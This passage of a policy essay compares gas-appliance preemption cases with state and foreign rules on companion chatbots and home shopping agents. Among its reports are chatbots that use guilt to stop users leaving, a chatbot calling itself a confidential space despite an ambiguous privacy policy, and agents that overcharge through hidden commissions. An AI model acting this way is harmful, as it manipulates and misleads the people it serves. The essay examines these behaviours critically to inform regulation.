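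Local conditions explain much of the disagreement, because regions with polluted air have a reason to act that a rural county with clean air does not. The Los Angeles region has the worst smog in the country. According to *Rinnai America Corp. v. SCAQMD* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling on the local air district's rule for water heaters and boilers, the district must cut nitrogen oxides by 124 tons a day to meet a federal ozone standard by 2038. That would leave emissions 83 per cent below current levels. If the district fails, it risks heavy fees and the loss of federal highway money.

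The district expects the rule alone to save 5.6 tons a day by 2058, which is about a twentieth of the required cut and twenty years after the deadline. This is hard to reconcile with the judges' figure that the rule will remove nearly 10 per cent of the region's emissions. The district argues that it needs similar rules for everything else that burns fuel.

Fuel prices also matter, because the same ban on gas heating can save money in one town and be expensive in another. If a heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity and a gas furnace turns 90 per cent of its fuel into heat, they cost the same to run when electricity is 3.3 times the price of gas per kilowatt-hour. For a house that needs 10,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, with gas at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the furnace costs $556 a year to run. The heat pump costs $400 if electricity is 12 cents a kilowatt-hour and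 $1,000 if it is 30 cents. Heat pumps also deliver less heat per unit of electricity in very cold places, so they cost more to run there.

The role of values is clearest in the states that forbid local gas bans. Arizona was the first, in 2020, and more than twenty others have followed. Supporters say households should choose their own fuel, but these laws also overrule cities whose voters want a ban. Texas and Utah have such laws, yet the Ninth Circuit lists both among the states that limit nitrogen oxides from water heaters. Their legislators evidently accept rules on appliance emissions but object to gas bans.

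### What federal law reserves

The federal law at issue is the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA), which Congress passed in 1975 after the Arab oil embargo. At first it relied on labels to encourage buyers to choose efficient appliances. In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set minimum efficiency standards for thirteen products, but the department declined and let states set their own. Manufacturers then faced different standards for the same refrigerator in different states. Their trade associations negotiated national standards with an environmental group, and Congress enacted them in 1987 with a broader preemption clause.

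Under the preemption clause of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA), once a federal standard covers a product, "no State regulation concerning the energy efficiency, energy use, or water use" of that product takes effect, with some exceptions. Furnaces, water heaters and kitchen ovens are covered. EPCA defines energy use as the amount of energy a product itself consumes "at point of use", measured by official test procedures.

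A state therefore needs an exemption to require furnaces to be more efficient than the federal minimum. It is less clear whether a state can ban furnaces or the pipes that supply them.

### Berkeley, New York and Los Angeles

In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas pipes in new buildings. The California Restaurant Association sued, and in April 2023 three Ninth Circuit judges held that the federal Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA) preempted the ordinance. According to the Daily Journal's *Emissions or energy use*, they read energy use as the gas an appliance consumes where people use it. A ban on gas pipes reduces that amount to zero, so they concluded that the ordinance regulated energy use, which Berkeley could not do either directly or by cutting off the fuel.

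The full court declined to rehear the case in January 2024. According to Justia's summary, Judge Michelle Friedland and seven colleagues dissented and urged other courts not to repeat what they considered a mistake. S&P Global reported that the decision discouraged similar bans well beyond the Ninth Circuit's western states.

The challengers to New York City's ban made the same argument, that a ban sets an appliance's maximum energy use at zero. On 30 June 2026, a three-judge Second Circuit panel unanimously rejected it in *Ass'n of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York*.

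She first held that energy use is a fixed number, which the manufacturer obtains in a laboratory before anyone buys the appliance. A furnace that tests at 50 million British thermal units a year keeps that figure whether the owner runs it all winter, leaves it in a warehouse or lives where the city forbids it. This reading fits other parts of EPCA, which require manufacturers to use the tested figure to calculate the running cost on the label. They could not do this if the figure depended on each household.

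She then asked whether the laws still "concerned" that number. They did not refer to it, since an inspector can enforce them without knowing how much energy any appliance uses. They restrict the type of energy, not the amount, and might even increase energy use in some buildings, because some gas appliances are more efficient than electric ones. The same court had blocked a city rule favouring hybrid taxis, but that rule used hybrids as a stand-in for fuel economy.

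The best argument against Pérez's reading comes from EPCA's exceptions. A state can ask the Department of Energy for permission to set its own efficiency rule, but the department can refuse if the rule would probably make a type of product unavailable in the state. It seems odd that the department could reject a strict furnace standard for that reason while the state could ban gas furnaces without asking. Pérez replied that exceptions are a poor guide to a rule's scope, and that Congress never promised buyers access to every covered product. Her reading fits the definition better, but it doesn't resolve this oddity.

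Two days later the Ninth Circuit upheld the Los Angeles rule by 2 to 1. Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the opinion, had joined Friedland's dissent, but as one of three judges she could not overrule the Berkeley decision. She distinguished it instead:

- Berkeley's ordinance blocked the supply of gas, while the Los Angeles rule limits exhaust and leaves the amount of energy alone.
- The district was carrying out its duties under another federal law, the Clean Air Act, and nothing in EPCA shows that Congress meant to interfere. The EPA has approved local limits on appliance exhaust since at least 1986, and 35 other jurisdictions have them.
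- The restaurant association, which was suing again, had conceded in the Berkeley case that rules on nitrogen oxides do not concern energy use.
- The challengers attacked the whole rule, so they had to show that it was invalid in every application. It also covers process heaters, which EPCA does not.

Judge Kenneth Lee dissented, calling the rule "strikingly similar" to Berkeley's (Nieves, *Federal court upholds Southern California gas appliance ban*, 2026). He has a point about the effect, since no ordinary gas burner can meet a limit of zero nitrogen oxides. On 13 August, the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Rinnai America, *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

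Denver's building code restricts gas appliances in certain new commercial buildings and blocks of flats. On 7 August Chief Judge Philip Brimmer, an appointee of George W. Bush, dismissed a challenge to it. *Federal court blocks effort to repeal Colorado gas appliance restrictions* (Farah, 2026) reports that he held that the federal preemption clause covers only state laws that regulate efficiency standards for manufacturers. Industry groups had also lost in Montgomery County, Maryland, and the District of Columbia in March (National Law Review).

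| Place | What the rule does | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Bans gas pipes in new buildings | Struck down, 2023 | Energy use means the gas consumed where people use the appliance |
| New York City and State | Ban fossil-fuel appliances in new buildings | Upheld 3–0, June 2026 | Energy use means a laboratory figure, which the bans do not touch |
| Los Angeles area | Phases out large water heaters, boilers and process heaters that emit nitrogen oxides | Upheld 2–1, July 2026 | The rule limits exhaust under the Clean Air Act |
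| Denver | Restricts gas appliances in some new buildings | Upheld by a trial judge, August 2026 | The clause covers only efficiency standards |

In the western states, then, an air district can prohibit an appliance's emissions, but a city cannot ban the gas piping that supplies it. The Clean Air Act concerns outdoor air, so a western city that wanted to protect cooks from nitrogen dioxide could not rely on the Act as Los Angeles did.

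### The Supreme Court and the federal retreat

Only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the conflict. On 26 August the Second Circuit refused to rehear the New York case, which gave the challengers until 24 November to ask the Supreme Court for review, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Association of Contracting Plumbers v. City of New York*. They had filed by 19 November, according to Cedar News' *Industry Brings Fight Over NYC Fossil Fuels Ban to Supreme Court* (2026). The other side normally gets at least thirty days to reply, so the justices are unlikely to decide before 2027 whether to hear the case. The state ban stays on hold while a timely petition is pending, according to Barclay Damon's *Petition for Rehearing Denied by Second Circuit*.

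The federal government has taken the industry's side. The Justice Department supported the challengers in the New York City case. It also dropped suits against two California cities after they repealed their gas bans, according to a March 2026 E&E News headline. NAHB, the home builders' association, is working with members of Congress on the Energy Choice Act, which would override state and local gas bans.

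The federal government has also backed away from its own appliance rules. In 2023 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters that only condensing models can meet. These models recover heat from the exhaust, and many houses would need new vents to use them. Gas associations sued and lost. In April 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that it now agreed with them, and on 8 June the Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case. The standards remain in force for now, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (Neustater, Welling and Mann, 2026).

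The Fifth Circuit struck down a Biden-era efficiency rule for gas stoves and other cooking appliances because the Department of Energy had skipped the normal public process, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Nebraska Helps Secure Major Victory Against Biden-Era Gas Stove Regulations*. The court did not reject the case for efficient stoves, and the rule did not address indoor air.

This retreat weakens the argument for preemption. In 1987 manufacturers accepted national standards in return for no longer having to meet separate state ones. If the department loosens those standards, buyers lose federal protection, and states cannot replace it with their own efficiency rules without an exemption. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the federal sensor standard for gas heaters displaced stricter local bans.

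### What moved two governments abroad

Dutch law once entitled almost every new home to a gas connection, and most homes burned gas from the Groningen field in the north. Extraction made the ground subside and set off earthquakes, including one of magnitude 3.6 near Huizinge in 2012 that damaged many houses. After another strong earthquake in January 2018, the government decided to close the field. From July that year, new homes generally could not have a gas connection. Officials acted to protect the climate and the people living above the field, and gave little weight to the health effects of cooking with gas. The change was easier to enforce than an American city's ban because the national government controlled both the field and the rules for the network.

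Evidence about indoor air led New South Wales, Australia, to start replacing the gas heaters without flues that many of its state schools used in classrooms. Guy Marks of the Woolcock Institute in Sydney led a trial with 400 pupils in 22 schools, in which classrooms switched between heaters with and without a flue. Neither the children nor the people recording their symptoms knew which was running. With unflued heaters, nitrogen dioxide was about 1.8 times as high. The odds of evening cough were 16 per cent higher and those of morning wheeze 38 per cent higher, though lung function did not change. The state began replacing the heaters after the results appeared in 2010, starting in the coldest areas.

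The trial cost far less than years of litigation, and it tested the heaters the government owned. But a government that runs the schools can replace its own heaters without requiring shops to display labels or getting a judge to approve a ban. The same result would have given an American regulator good evidence about classrooms, but it would not have settled the argument about private homes.

### Twelve state laws on companion chatbots

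American states have moved much faster on companion chatbots than on gas. By September 2026, twelve had passed chatbot laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the rest take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The table combines their comparison with the reminder intervals in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which was published before Hawaii's law was signed. In the table, "relationship bots" act like a person and keep up a relationship over several sessions. "Any conversational bot" covers any system that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

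| State | Products covered | Reminder that the user is talking to AI | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Relationship bots | Minors, every 3 hours | Yes |
| Colorado | Any conversational bot | Everyone, every 3 hours | Yes; operators must estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | Any conversational bot | Adults every 3 hours, minors hourly | No bot that could foreseeably do listed harms |
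| Georgia | Relationship bots | Everyone, every 3 hours | Yes; age estimates where sexual content is a risk |
| Hawaii | Relationship bots, with no business exemption | Disclosure required | Yes |
| Idaho | Any conversational bot | Minors, every 3 hours | Yes |
| Iowa | Any conversational bot | Everyone, every 3 hours | Yes |
| Nebraska | Any conversational bot | Minors, every 3 hours | Yes |
| New York | Relationship bots | Everyone, every 3 hours | None in this law |
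| Oregon | Relationship bots | Minors, every 3 hours | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Relationship bots | Everyone, every 3 hours | None |
| Washington | Relationship bots | Adults every 3 hours, minors hourly | Yes; no bot may claim to be human to anyone |

New York and California have since passed the stricter laws on children described earlier. The twelve laws are most similar on emergencies. All require a crisis protocol, and Oregon's also requires clinical expertise in deciding what happens when a user keeps talking about suicide after getting a helpline number.

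The reminders differ more in practice than they appear to in the table. A child who chats for 90 minutes at a time gets a reminder partway through in Connecticut and Washington, but not in the other states that set an interval. An adult who talks to a companion for half an hour six times a day may never reach three continuous hours in any state, despite talking to it for 21 hours a week.

Connecticut's rule on chatbots for minors is the closest to a ban. Most states require reasonable measures to prevent bad outputs, so a company can defend itself by describing its precautions. Connecticut's test is whether the chatbot could foreseeably do the harm at all. Few chatbots could pass that test if a court read it strictly.

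Enforcement also varies. New York and most of the other states leave it to their attorneys general, whose staff and interest in chatbots will vary. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules in August 2026. California, Oregon and Washington also let injured users sue. Private lawsuits don't depend on an official's priorities, but they work badly for harm that develops slowly.

Arizona's legislature also passed a companion bill in 2026, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

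### Federal efforts to stop state AI laws

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override such laws, except those on child safety. State laws on AI companions may therefore be safer from federal override than most other state AI laws, at least where they protect children.

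An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Gas companies could rely on a preemption clause that Congress enacted in 1987, but no comparable statute covers chatbots. Chatbot companies can still argue that a state law compels or restricts speech, as appliance makers did over Colorado's stove label, or that it burdens trade between states. The speech argument is stronger against a rule that makes a chatbot avoid certain opinions than against one that limits hours of use.

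### The European Union, China and Australia

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm. The act's preamble states that such harm can accumulate over time, a problem much like that of companion apps. A regulator would still have to show that the system was likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 the act has also required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious.

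The strongest European action so far came under older privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined the company €5 million in 2025. The authority already had the power to order this, so it did not have to wait for studies of loneliness.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that went further into private conversations. Operators would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene at signs of addiction, and prompt people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The draft does more to address slow harm than most American laws do, but monitoring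 every user for dependence would wrongly flag many people. It would also give companies, and perhaps officials, a detailed record of people's feelings, which many Americans would consider worse than the original problem.

Australia relied on its existing online content regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who said that school nurses had reported children of ten and eleven spending hours a day with AI companions. Industry codes that she registered in 2025 took effect in March 2026 and require companion services to use age checks to keep children away from sexual conversations and material encouraging self-harm. The codes deal with harmful content more than with time spent, so a child could still spend five hours a day talking to a companion that avoids such content.

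None of these governments had year-long evidence on children. They differed mostly in what they feared, how much monitoring they would accept and which agency already had the power to act.

### What local variation costs and what it could teach

A manufacturer that builds a different version of a furnace for each of the fifty states pays for fifty sets of tests, and NAHB complains that builders who work in several states have to follow different rules. Pérez thought a choice between gas and electric appliances complicated production much less than fifty efficiency standards would. That seems right, because manufacturers already sell both kinds.

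Software companies can often avoid the cost by applying the strictest rule everywhere. Reminding minors every hour and adults every three hours would satisfy every interval in the table. The definitions of a companion are harder to reconcile, and Connecticut's capability test could lead some companies to keep minors out. A state's rules may also affect users in other states, whose voters never approved them.

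Differences between jurisdictions could show which rules work. Hampson, for example, compared carbon monoxide deaths in states with and without alarm laws, though the comparison was weak. No published study seems to compare residents' health before and after a local gas ban. Most of the companion laws have not come into force, so nobody can have measured their effects.

New York City's law offers a good opportunity. It covers low-rise buildings whose developers applied for permits from January 2024, so researchers could compare the air in those homes with the air in similar buildings whose developers applied just before. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups, when homes vary by a standard deviation σ, they would need roughly

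n = 16σ²/Δ² homes in each group

If the standard deviation is 10 parts per billion, detecting the 10 ppb gap measured between gas and electric homes in the San Joaquin Valley would take only 16 homes in each group. Detecting the 1.7 ppb that Kashtan and colleagues modelled for the median household would take about 550, which is also feasible. Detecting a change in childhood asthma could take more than 20,000 children in each group, so the study should measure the air first. Some developers may have hurried their applications to avoid the law, so researchers would have to check that the two groups of buildings were otherwise alike.

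The neighbouring states of Washington and Oregon offer an even simpler test of reminders, since both their laws take effect in 2027. Washington's will require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, while Oregon's will require them every three hours for minors and not at all for adults. Researchers could compare how session lengths change on each side of the border if operators follow each state's rule separately and release usage figures by state and age group. The figures would have to go back to 2026, before the reminders begin, and either state could request them without the other's permission.

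## Whether the lessons from home air apply to household AI

Laws that require a chatbot to give users reminders every hour or every three hours treat time spent as a measure of exposure, and radon rules work in a similar way. Breathing air at 4 picocuries per litre for a year adds much the same exposure in any house, so a regulator can set one level and advise everyone to act on it. The table compares a companion app with radon and with a gas stove. The stove is the closer match because people choose to buy it.

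| Question | Radon | Gas stove | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a unit of dose? | Yes, concentration multiplied by time | Yes, for nitrogen dioxide | Hours are easy to count, but their effect varies |
| Is there a level at which to act? | Yes, 4 picocuries per litre in the US | WHO guidelines, but no agreed indoor standard | Some legal time limits, but nobody has measured the risk per hour |
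| Does the harm have one mechanism? | Yes, alpha particles damage lung cells | Mostly, the gas inflames the airways | No, researchers propose many |
| Is the exposure itself a benefit? | No | No, people want the heat and not the exhaust | Often |
| Does the product change after purchase? | Little, apart from building work and the seasons | Slowly, as burners age | Yes, whenever the operator updates it |
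| What does stopping cost? | About $1,800 for a repair | A new stove and perhaps new wiring | Little money, but sometimes grief |

Radon's unit of exposure works because it multiplies concentration by time, so twice the concentration for half the time counts as the same exposure. A similar unit for companion apps would multiply hours of use by how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship. Kirk and colleagues came close to building one with chatbots whose relationship-seeking could be adjusted. But attachment, the wish for more AI companionship and liking for the chatbot all peaked at moderate relationship-seeking and were lower at the maximum. A regulator who ranked chatbots by relationship-seeking would therefore worry most about those that produce less attachment than moderate ones.

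Reliance also depends on the subject of conversation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings or politics with an AI for the same few minutes a day. Those who discussed their feelings relied on it more, and the gap grew from 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

### Trying to write an action level

China already has a rule based on hours of use. Its final rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Just Security reports that they keep the draft's requirement to remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

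Suppose a regulator turned this into an action level of two hours a day. In October 2026 the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told a court that Character.AI customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The average user would therefore be at the action level, whereas the average American home has a radon level less than a third of the action level for radon.

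The share of users above the regulator's level depends on how use varies among them. If use follows an exponential distribution, in which many people use the app briefly and a few use it for most of the day, the share above h hours is e^(−h/2). About 37 per cent of users would then exceed the mean of two hours a day. For one user in 15 to exceed the level, the same share as American homes above the radon action level, the regulator would have to set it at 5.4 hours a day.

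The only argument for a threshold of 5.4 hours of chatbot use a day is that it flags a manageable number of people. The EPA can estimate how many people radon kills at its action level, but nobody can give an equivalent figure for that much chatbot use.

A regulator could instead look for a change in each person's use, such as a doubling over three months. Four invented users illustrate how the two rules would work in practice.

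| User | Over two hours a day? | Doubled in three months? |
|---|---|---|
| A hobby writer who has played out stories with the app for four hours a day for two years, and sees friends often | Yes | No |
| A widower who has gone from nothing to an hour a day since his wife died, and finds it a comfort | No | Yes |
| A student who has gone from 20 to 90 minutes a day and stopped seeing friends | No | Yes |
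| A man who has used it for five hours a day for a year and talks to nobody else | Yes | No |

The student and the isolated man are the worrying cases, but neither rule separates them from the writer and the widower. Flagging anyone who meets at least one rule would flag all four people, while flagging only those who meet both would flag nobody.

Counting hours of use also misses people who talk to several products. A radon kit measures the radon in the air whatever its source, but each operator sees only the use of its own app. Kirk and colleagues found that people who used AI for company or emotional support mostly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68 per cent), and only 5 per cent used an app designed for companionship.

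A dependence score would be based on what people say as well as how long they talk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports one attempt, in which the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It cautions that small differences in method can change such figures considerably because these conversations are so rare. For example, if 0.15 per cent of users have this attachment and the system also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, the company will report about 0.25 per cent, which is two thirds higher than the true figure.

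Experts would also disagree about where to set the threshold. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether chatbot replies to distressed users were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. It is probably no easier to judge from a transcript whether a stranger depends too much on a chatbot. If a high score required the operator to act, the operator would also have a reason to define dependence narrowly.

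The best use of a threshold may be to prompt people to consider acting, as the EPA does when it suggests that they consider a repair at a radon level of 2 picocuries per litre. An operator could show any adult who uses its app for more than two hours a day their own usage figures and a button for pausing the app, without telling anybody else. A poorly founded threshold does little harm if it only triggers a message that the user can ignore, but that message would probably also do little good for the man who talks to nobody but the AI.

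### When the exposure is what people want

Critics of the public-health comparison have a strong point about benefits. Lowering radon costs only money because nobody wants it, but people want company and may be worse off with less of it. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that human-like qualities are essential to a companion's purpose, and that benefits and harms presumably both grow with them. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, notes that New York's Office for the Aging gives older people AI companions for free. It tried 900 devices in a pilot, and the state now budgets $700,000 for them.

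The same dispute appears in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a collection of letters in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, doubts that anything short of prohibition would reliably protect minors. Jonathan Zittrain and a Harvard colleague reply that blocking access also causes harm, because it removes the good uses and distracts from making better chatbots.

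Another objection is that rules on a chatbot's words restrict speech, which emission limits do not.

These objections show that less use of household AI is not always better, as less radon is. They do less to weaken the comparison with a gas stove. A hood that vents outdoors removes the exhaust and leaves the heat, and a company could likewise remove some features of a companion app without taking away what users came for. The clearest example is the way some apps respond when a user tries to leave. In a 2025 study of 1,200 chatbot farewells, the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas and his team found that more than a third used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep the user talking, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. A tester could send an app 1,000 goodbyes and measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points. A regulator could then set a limit without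 knowing how many hours of use are harmful.

A chatbot's warmth is harder to separate from its benefits. In the British trial, people rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so many users would lose little with a cooler chatbot. But the widower uses his mainly for its warmth.

Losing an AI companion can also cause distress. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes mourning ceremonies in Japan after Sony stopped repairing its robot dogs, and complaints of loss when OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's main menu. At the end of the British trial, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Those who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had had a single conversation, although the researchers did not assign people to those groups at random.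 Removing radon from a home causes no such distress, but a regulator who ordered a companion off the market would need to give users notice and time to say goodbye, and should count their distress as a harm caused by the order.

### What the operator can see

The largest difference between the two cases is who holds the information. Nobody knows a house's radon level until someone tests the air, but the operator of a companion app has a record of every conversation, including how long each person talks, at what time of night, and how often they mention friends. It can compare what users did before and after a change to the product. The operator may therefore be able to see a harm that builds up too slowly for the user to notice.

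Radon researchers know who died of lung cancer but have to estimate how much radon those people breathed. By contrast, a chatbot's operator has an almost complete record of each user's conversations but learns of harm only if the user mentions it. A user who gave up choir practice may never have told the chatbot that he sang. Conversations alone therefore cannot show whether an app makes people lonelier, so researchers have to link them to surveys of the same users, as the MIT and OpenAI trial did for four weeks.

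Even so, the records would allow much more than regulators now ask for. Every three months, operators could publish how daily use is distributed, what share of users have doubled their hours, and how often the chatbot tries to stop people leaving, all without anyone outside the company reading a conversation. Researchers could ask users for permission to combine their records with a yearly questionnaire. An auditor could check whether figures like these got worse after an update, which outside testers of a chatbot cannot do.

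Updates matter because they can change the product quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports scores from a test of how ChatGPT replies to users who seem too reliant on it. The version of 15 August 2025 scored 0.507 out of 1, and the version of 3 October scored 0.976. If those scores are right, a test result from August was badly out of date seven weeks later, whereas a gas heater with a sensor that passed its test in 1985 would have remained much the same. OpenAI designed and ran the ChatGPT test itself, using conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

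OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, as Teo and colleagues note. Only an operator could easily have found this important weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists it among the problems the company was working on. The people who talked longest may have had the weakest protection. That October the company estimated that its newer models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations.

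OpenAI has since begun to look for risk across separate conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that the company keeps for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. This shows that an operator can detect a pattern that no single message reveals. But the company uses the notes only for self-harm and harm to others. It says it may try similar methods next in biology and cyber safety, and does not mention slow dependence.

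An operator also has reasons not to look for harm, or not to publish what it finds. PFAS, the long-lasting industrial chemicals often called forever chemicals, are a better precedent here than radon, which no company makes. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at DuPont saw around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Unlike DuPont, which had to run experiments to learn of the harm, an AI operator collects much of its evidence by running the service.

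Outsiders who test from the user's side learn far less. In October 2026 a campaign group set up four ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent's account, and asked about suicide, drugs and eating disorders. Two of the four parents received no alert, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The group could not tell whether the software had missed the conversations or a human reviewer had decided against a warning. OpenAI could presumably tell from its records.

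### What the record costs in privacy

A radon test produces one number about a house, whereas an AI companion's records may include a person's affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence. The chatbot had told users who asked that it was "a safe, confidential space", Smalley reports, while the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the written privacy policy ambiguous. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a chatbot posing as a therapist had made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups.

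The lead bidder offered $10 million for the app, its models, the user accounts and the conversations, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users again. The platform has about 12 million monthly users, so the offer was worth about 83 cents per user. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review any transfer (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The auction was due on 1 December.

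The states warned that a buyer could also reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

If a law required operators to keep every conversation for auditors, more private data could be sold when an operator went bankrupt. But deleting everything after a month would destroy evidence of harm that takes a year to develop. One compromise is to keep only the data needed for long-term comparisons, such as each user's weekly hours of use. Those 52 numbers a year are far less revealing than the conversations. Operators could delete the conversations after a short period unless the user asks to keep them or agrees to take part in a study. Auditors could inspect a sample on the company's premises and take away only totals.

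Relying on weekly totals would leave some harm undetected, such as a chatbot criticising someone's husband for months. Users might reasonably accept that, because a regulator searching everyone's conversations for slow harm would need the kind of surveillance that many users came to the app to escape.

### Other comparisons and what they would change

The essay on forever chemicals also concerns environmental health, but it focuses on the politics of measurement rather than exposure. In the 1970s American agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council told them to separate estimating how much harm there is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). The arguments continued. In May 2025 President Trump, citing no new evidence, ordered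 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the assumption that radiation risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. Estimates of radon risk use the same assumption.

For companion apps, this comparison would mean paying independent scientists to define and measure dependence before officials choose a limit, with operators doing neither job. That is good advice whether or not chatbots resemble chemicals. The essay also discusses the argument of Peter Sandman, who had studied New Jersey's indifference to radon, that officials must deal with public outrage as well as hazard. Radon is a large hazard that angers hardly anyone, while companion apps cause a lot of anger on much thinner evidence of harm, so a regulator who considered only hazard or only outrage would neglect one of these problems. The essay concedes that the analogy is limited because small changes to an AI model can alter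 its safety, while the physics of radiation stays the same.

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, focuses on the relationship between users and AI companions. She argues that companions differ from other software because they involve attachment, the vulnerability that follows from it and unequal power, all of which family law already deals with. She describes users as "in a relationship with a tech company". Under her approach, a regulator would care more about whether users can leave easily than about how many hours they stay. Therapy chatbots would need a licence similar to a human therapist's. She also expects states to act before Congress does, and the public to accept rules for minors more readily than rules for adults.

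The comparison with family law accounts for what people lose when they stop using household AI, which the comparison with radon leaves out. It is less useful for mild harm, because courts seldom intervene when a competent adult stays in a relationship that makes them only slightly lonelier.

Knox and colleagues list harmful traits of AI companions rather than choosing a single analogy. They trace each trait back to possible causes and forward to possible effects, and describe most of these links as hypotheses to test. One trait is that an AI companion never has a natural reason to end the relationship. A designer could give it one, as with the electronic pets that grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying. By their definition, a companion harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. This definition is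 particularly useful because a regulator who adopted it would not have to prove that an app is worse than no app at all. The operator could give half its users a version without the trait and see whether they fared better.

Teo and colleagues think the law needs a separate theory of harm for AI companions. Existing rules protect groups whom legislators can identify in advance, such as children, but a healthy adult may become vulnerable only through months of use. Radon officials can warn smokers beforehand that they face the greatest danger, but nobody can yet say with much confidence who is most at risk from chatbots. Loneliness is an obvious possible risk factor.

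Zittrain and his colleague would require a minor to choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation, and would lock that role until the conversation ends. Operators could then switch off some roles below a certain age. This would also partly solve the problem with hours, since an operator could count time spent with a companion separately from time spent with a tutor. The proposal depends on the chatbot staying in its role, which a tester would have to check.

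Others would fit AI companions into existing regulatory categories. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises proposals to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices and to license AI engineers as professionals. Both proposals would put a qualified person or agency between the product and the user, but neither would establish how much use is too much.

### Home agents

The comparison with home air works better for agents that run errands, because much of their harm leaves a record, such as a grocery receipt. The natural measure of dose is the amount the household paid above the best suitable offer. A regulator could set an action level, such as an average overcharge of 1 per cent, above which the company must explain the overcharge. Hidden commissions and careless searches both raise the price, so this measure would cover either. Like exhaust, the overcharge can be removed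 without losing the benefit, since the household keeps the same groceries and the same free time.

Households can usually stop using a shopping agent with little effort beyond entering their preferences somewhere else. However, an agent that shops fairly in March may not do so in June after an update, so each entry in the record should identify the version that made the choice.

However, households will rarely check an agent's decisions themselves. If an agent made 40 small decisions a day, reviewing each for one minute would take 243 hours a year, or about six working weeks. Noam Kolt, a law professor whose proposal appears in The Regulatory Review, argues that agents can act at a pace and volume that no human could match, and wants their behaviour made understandable to the people responsible for them. Checking only a sample would still take a single household too long, because detecting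 a 2 per cent overcharge requires about 200 comparisons, or nearly four years at one a week. A consumer group could finish in a week by collecting one comparison from each of 200 households, much as radon surveys estimate levels across a region from single tests in many homes.

The group would need more than receipts, which show what the agent bought but not which offers it passed over or who paid the company. Regulators could require agents to keep a standard log of the options considered, the reason for the choice and any commission, and to give the household a copy. Some choices would still be hard to judge, since the insurer with the cheapest policy may later refuse a claim.

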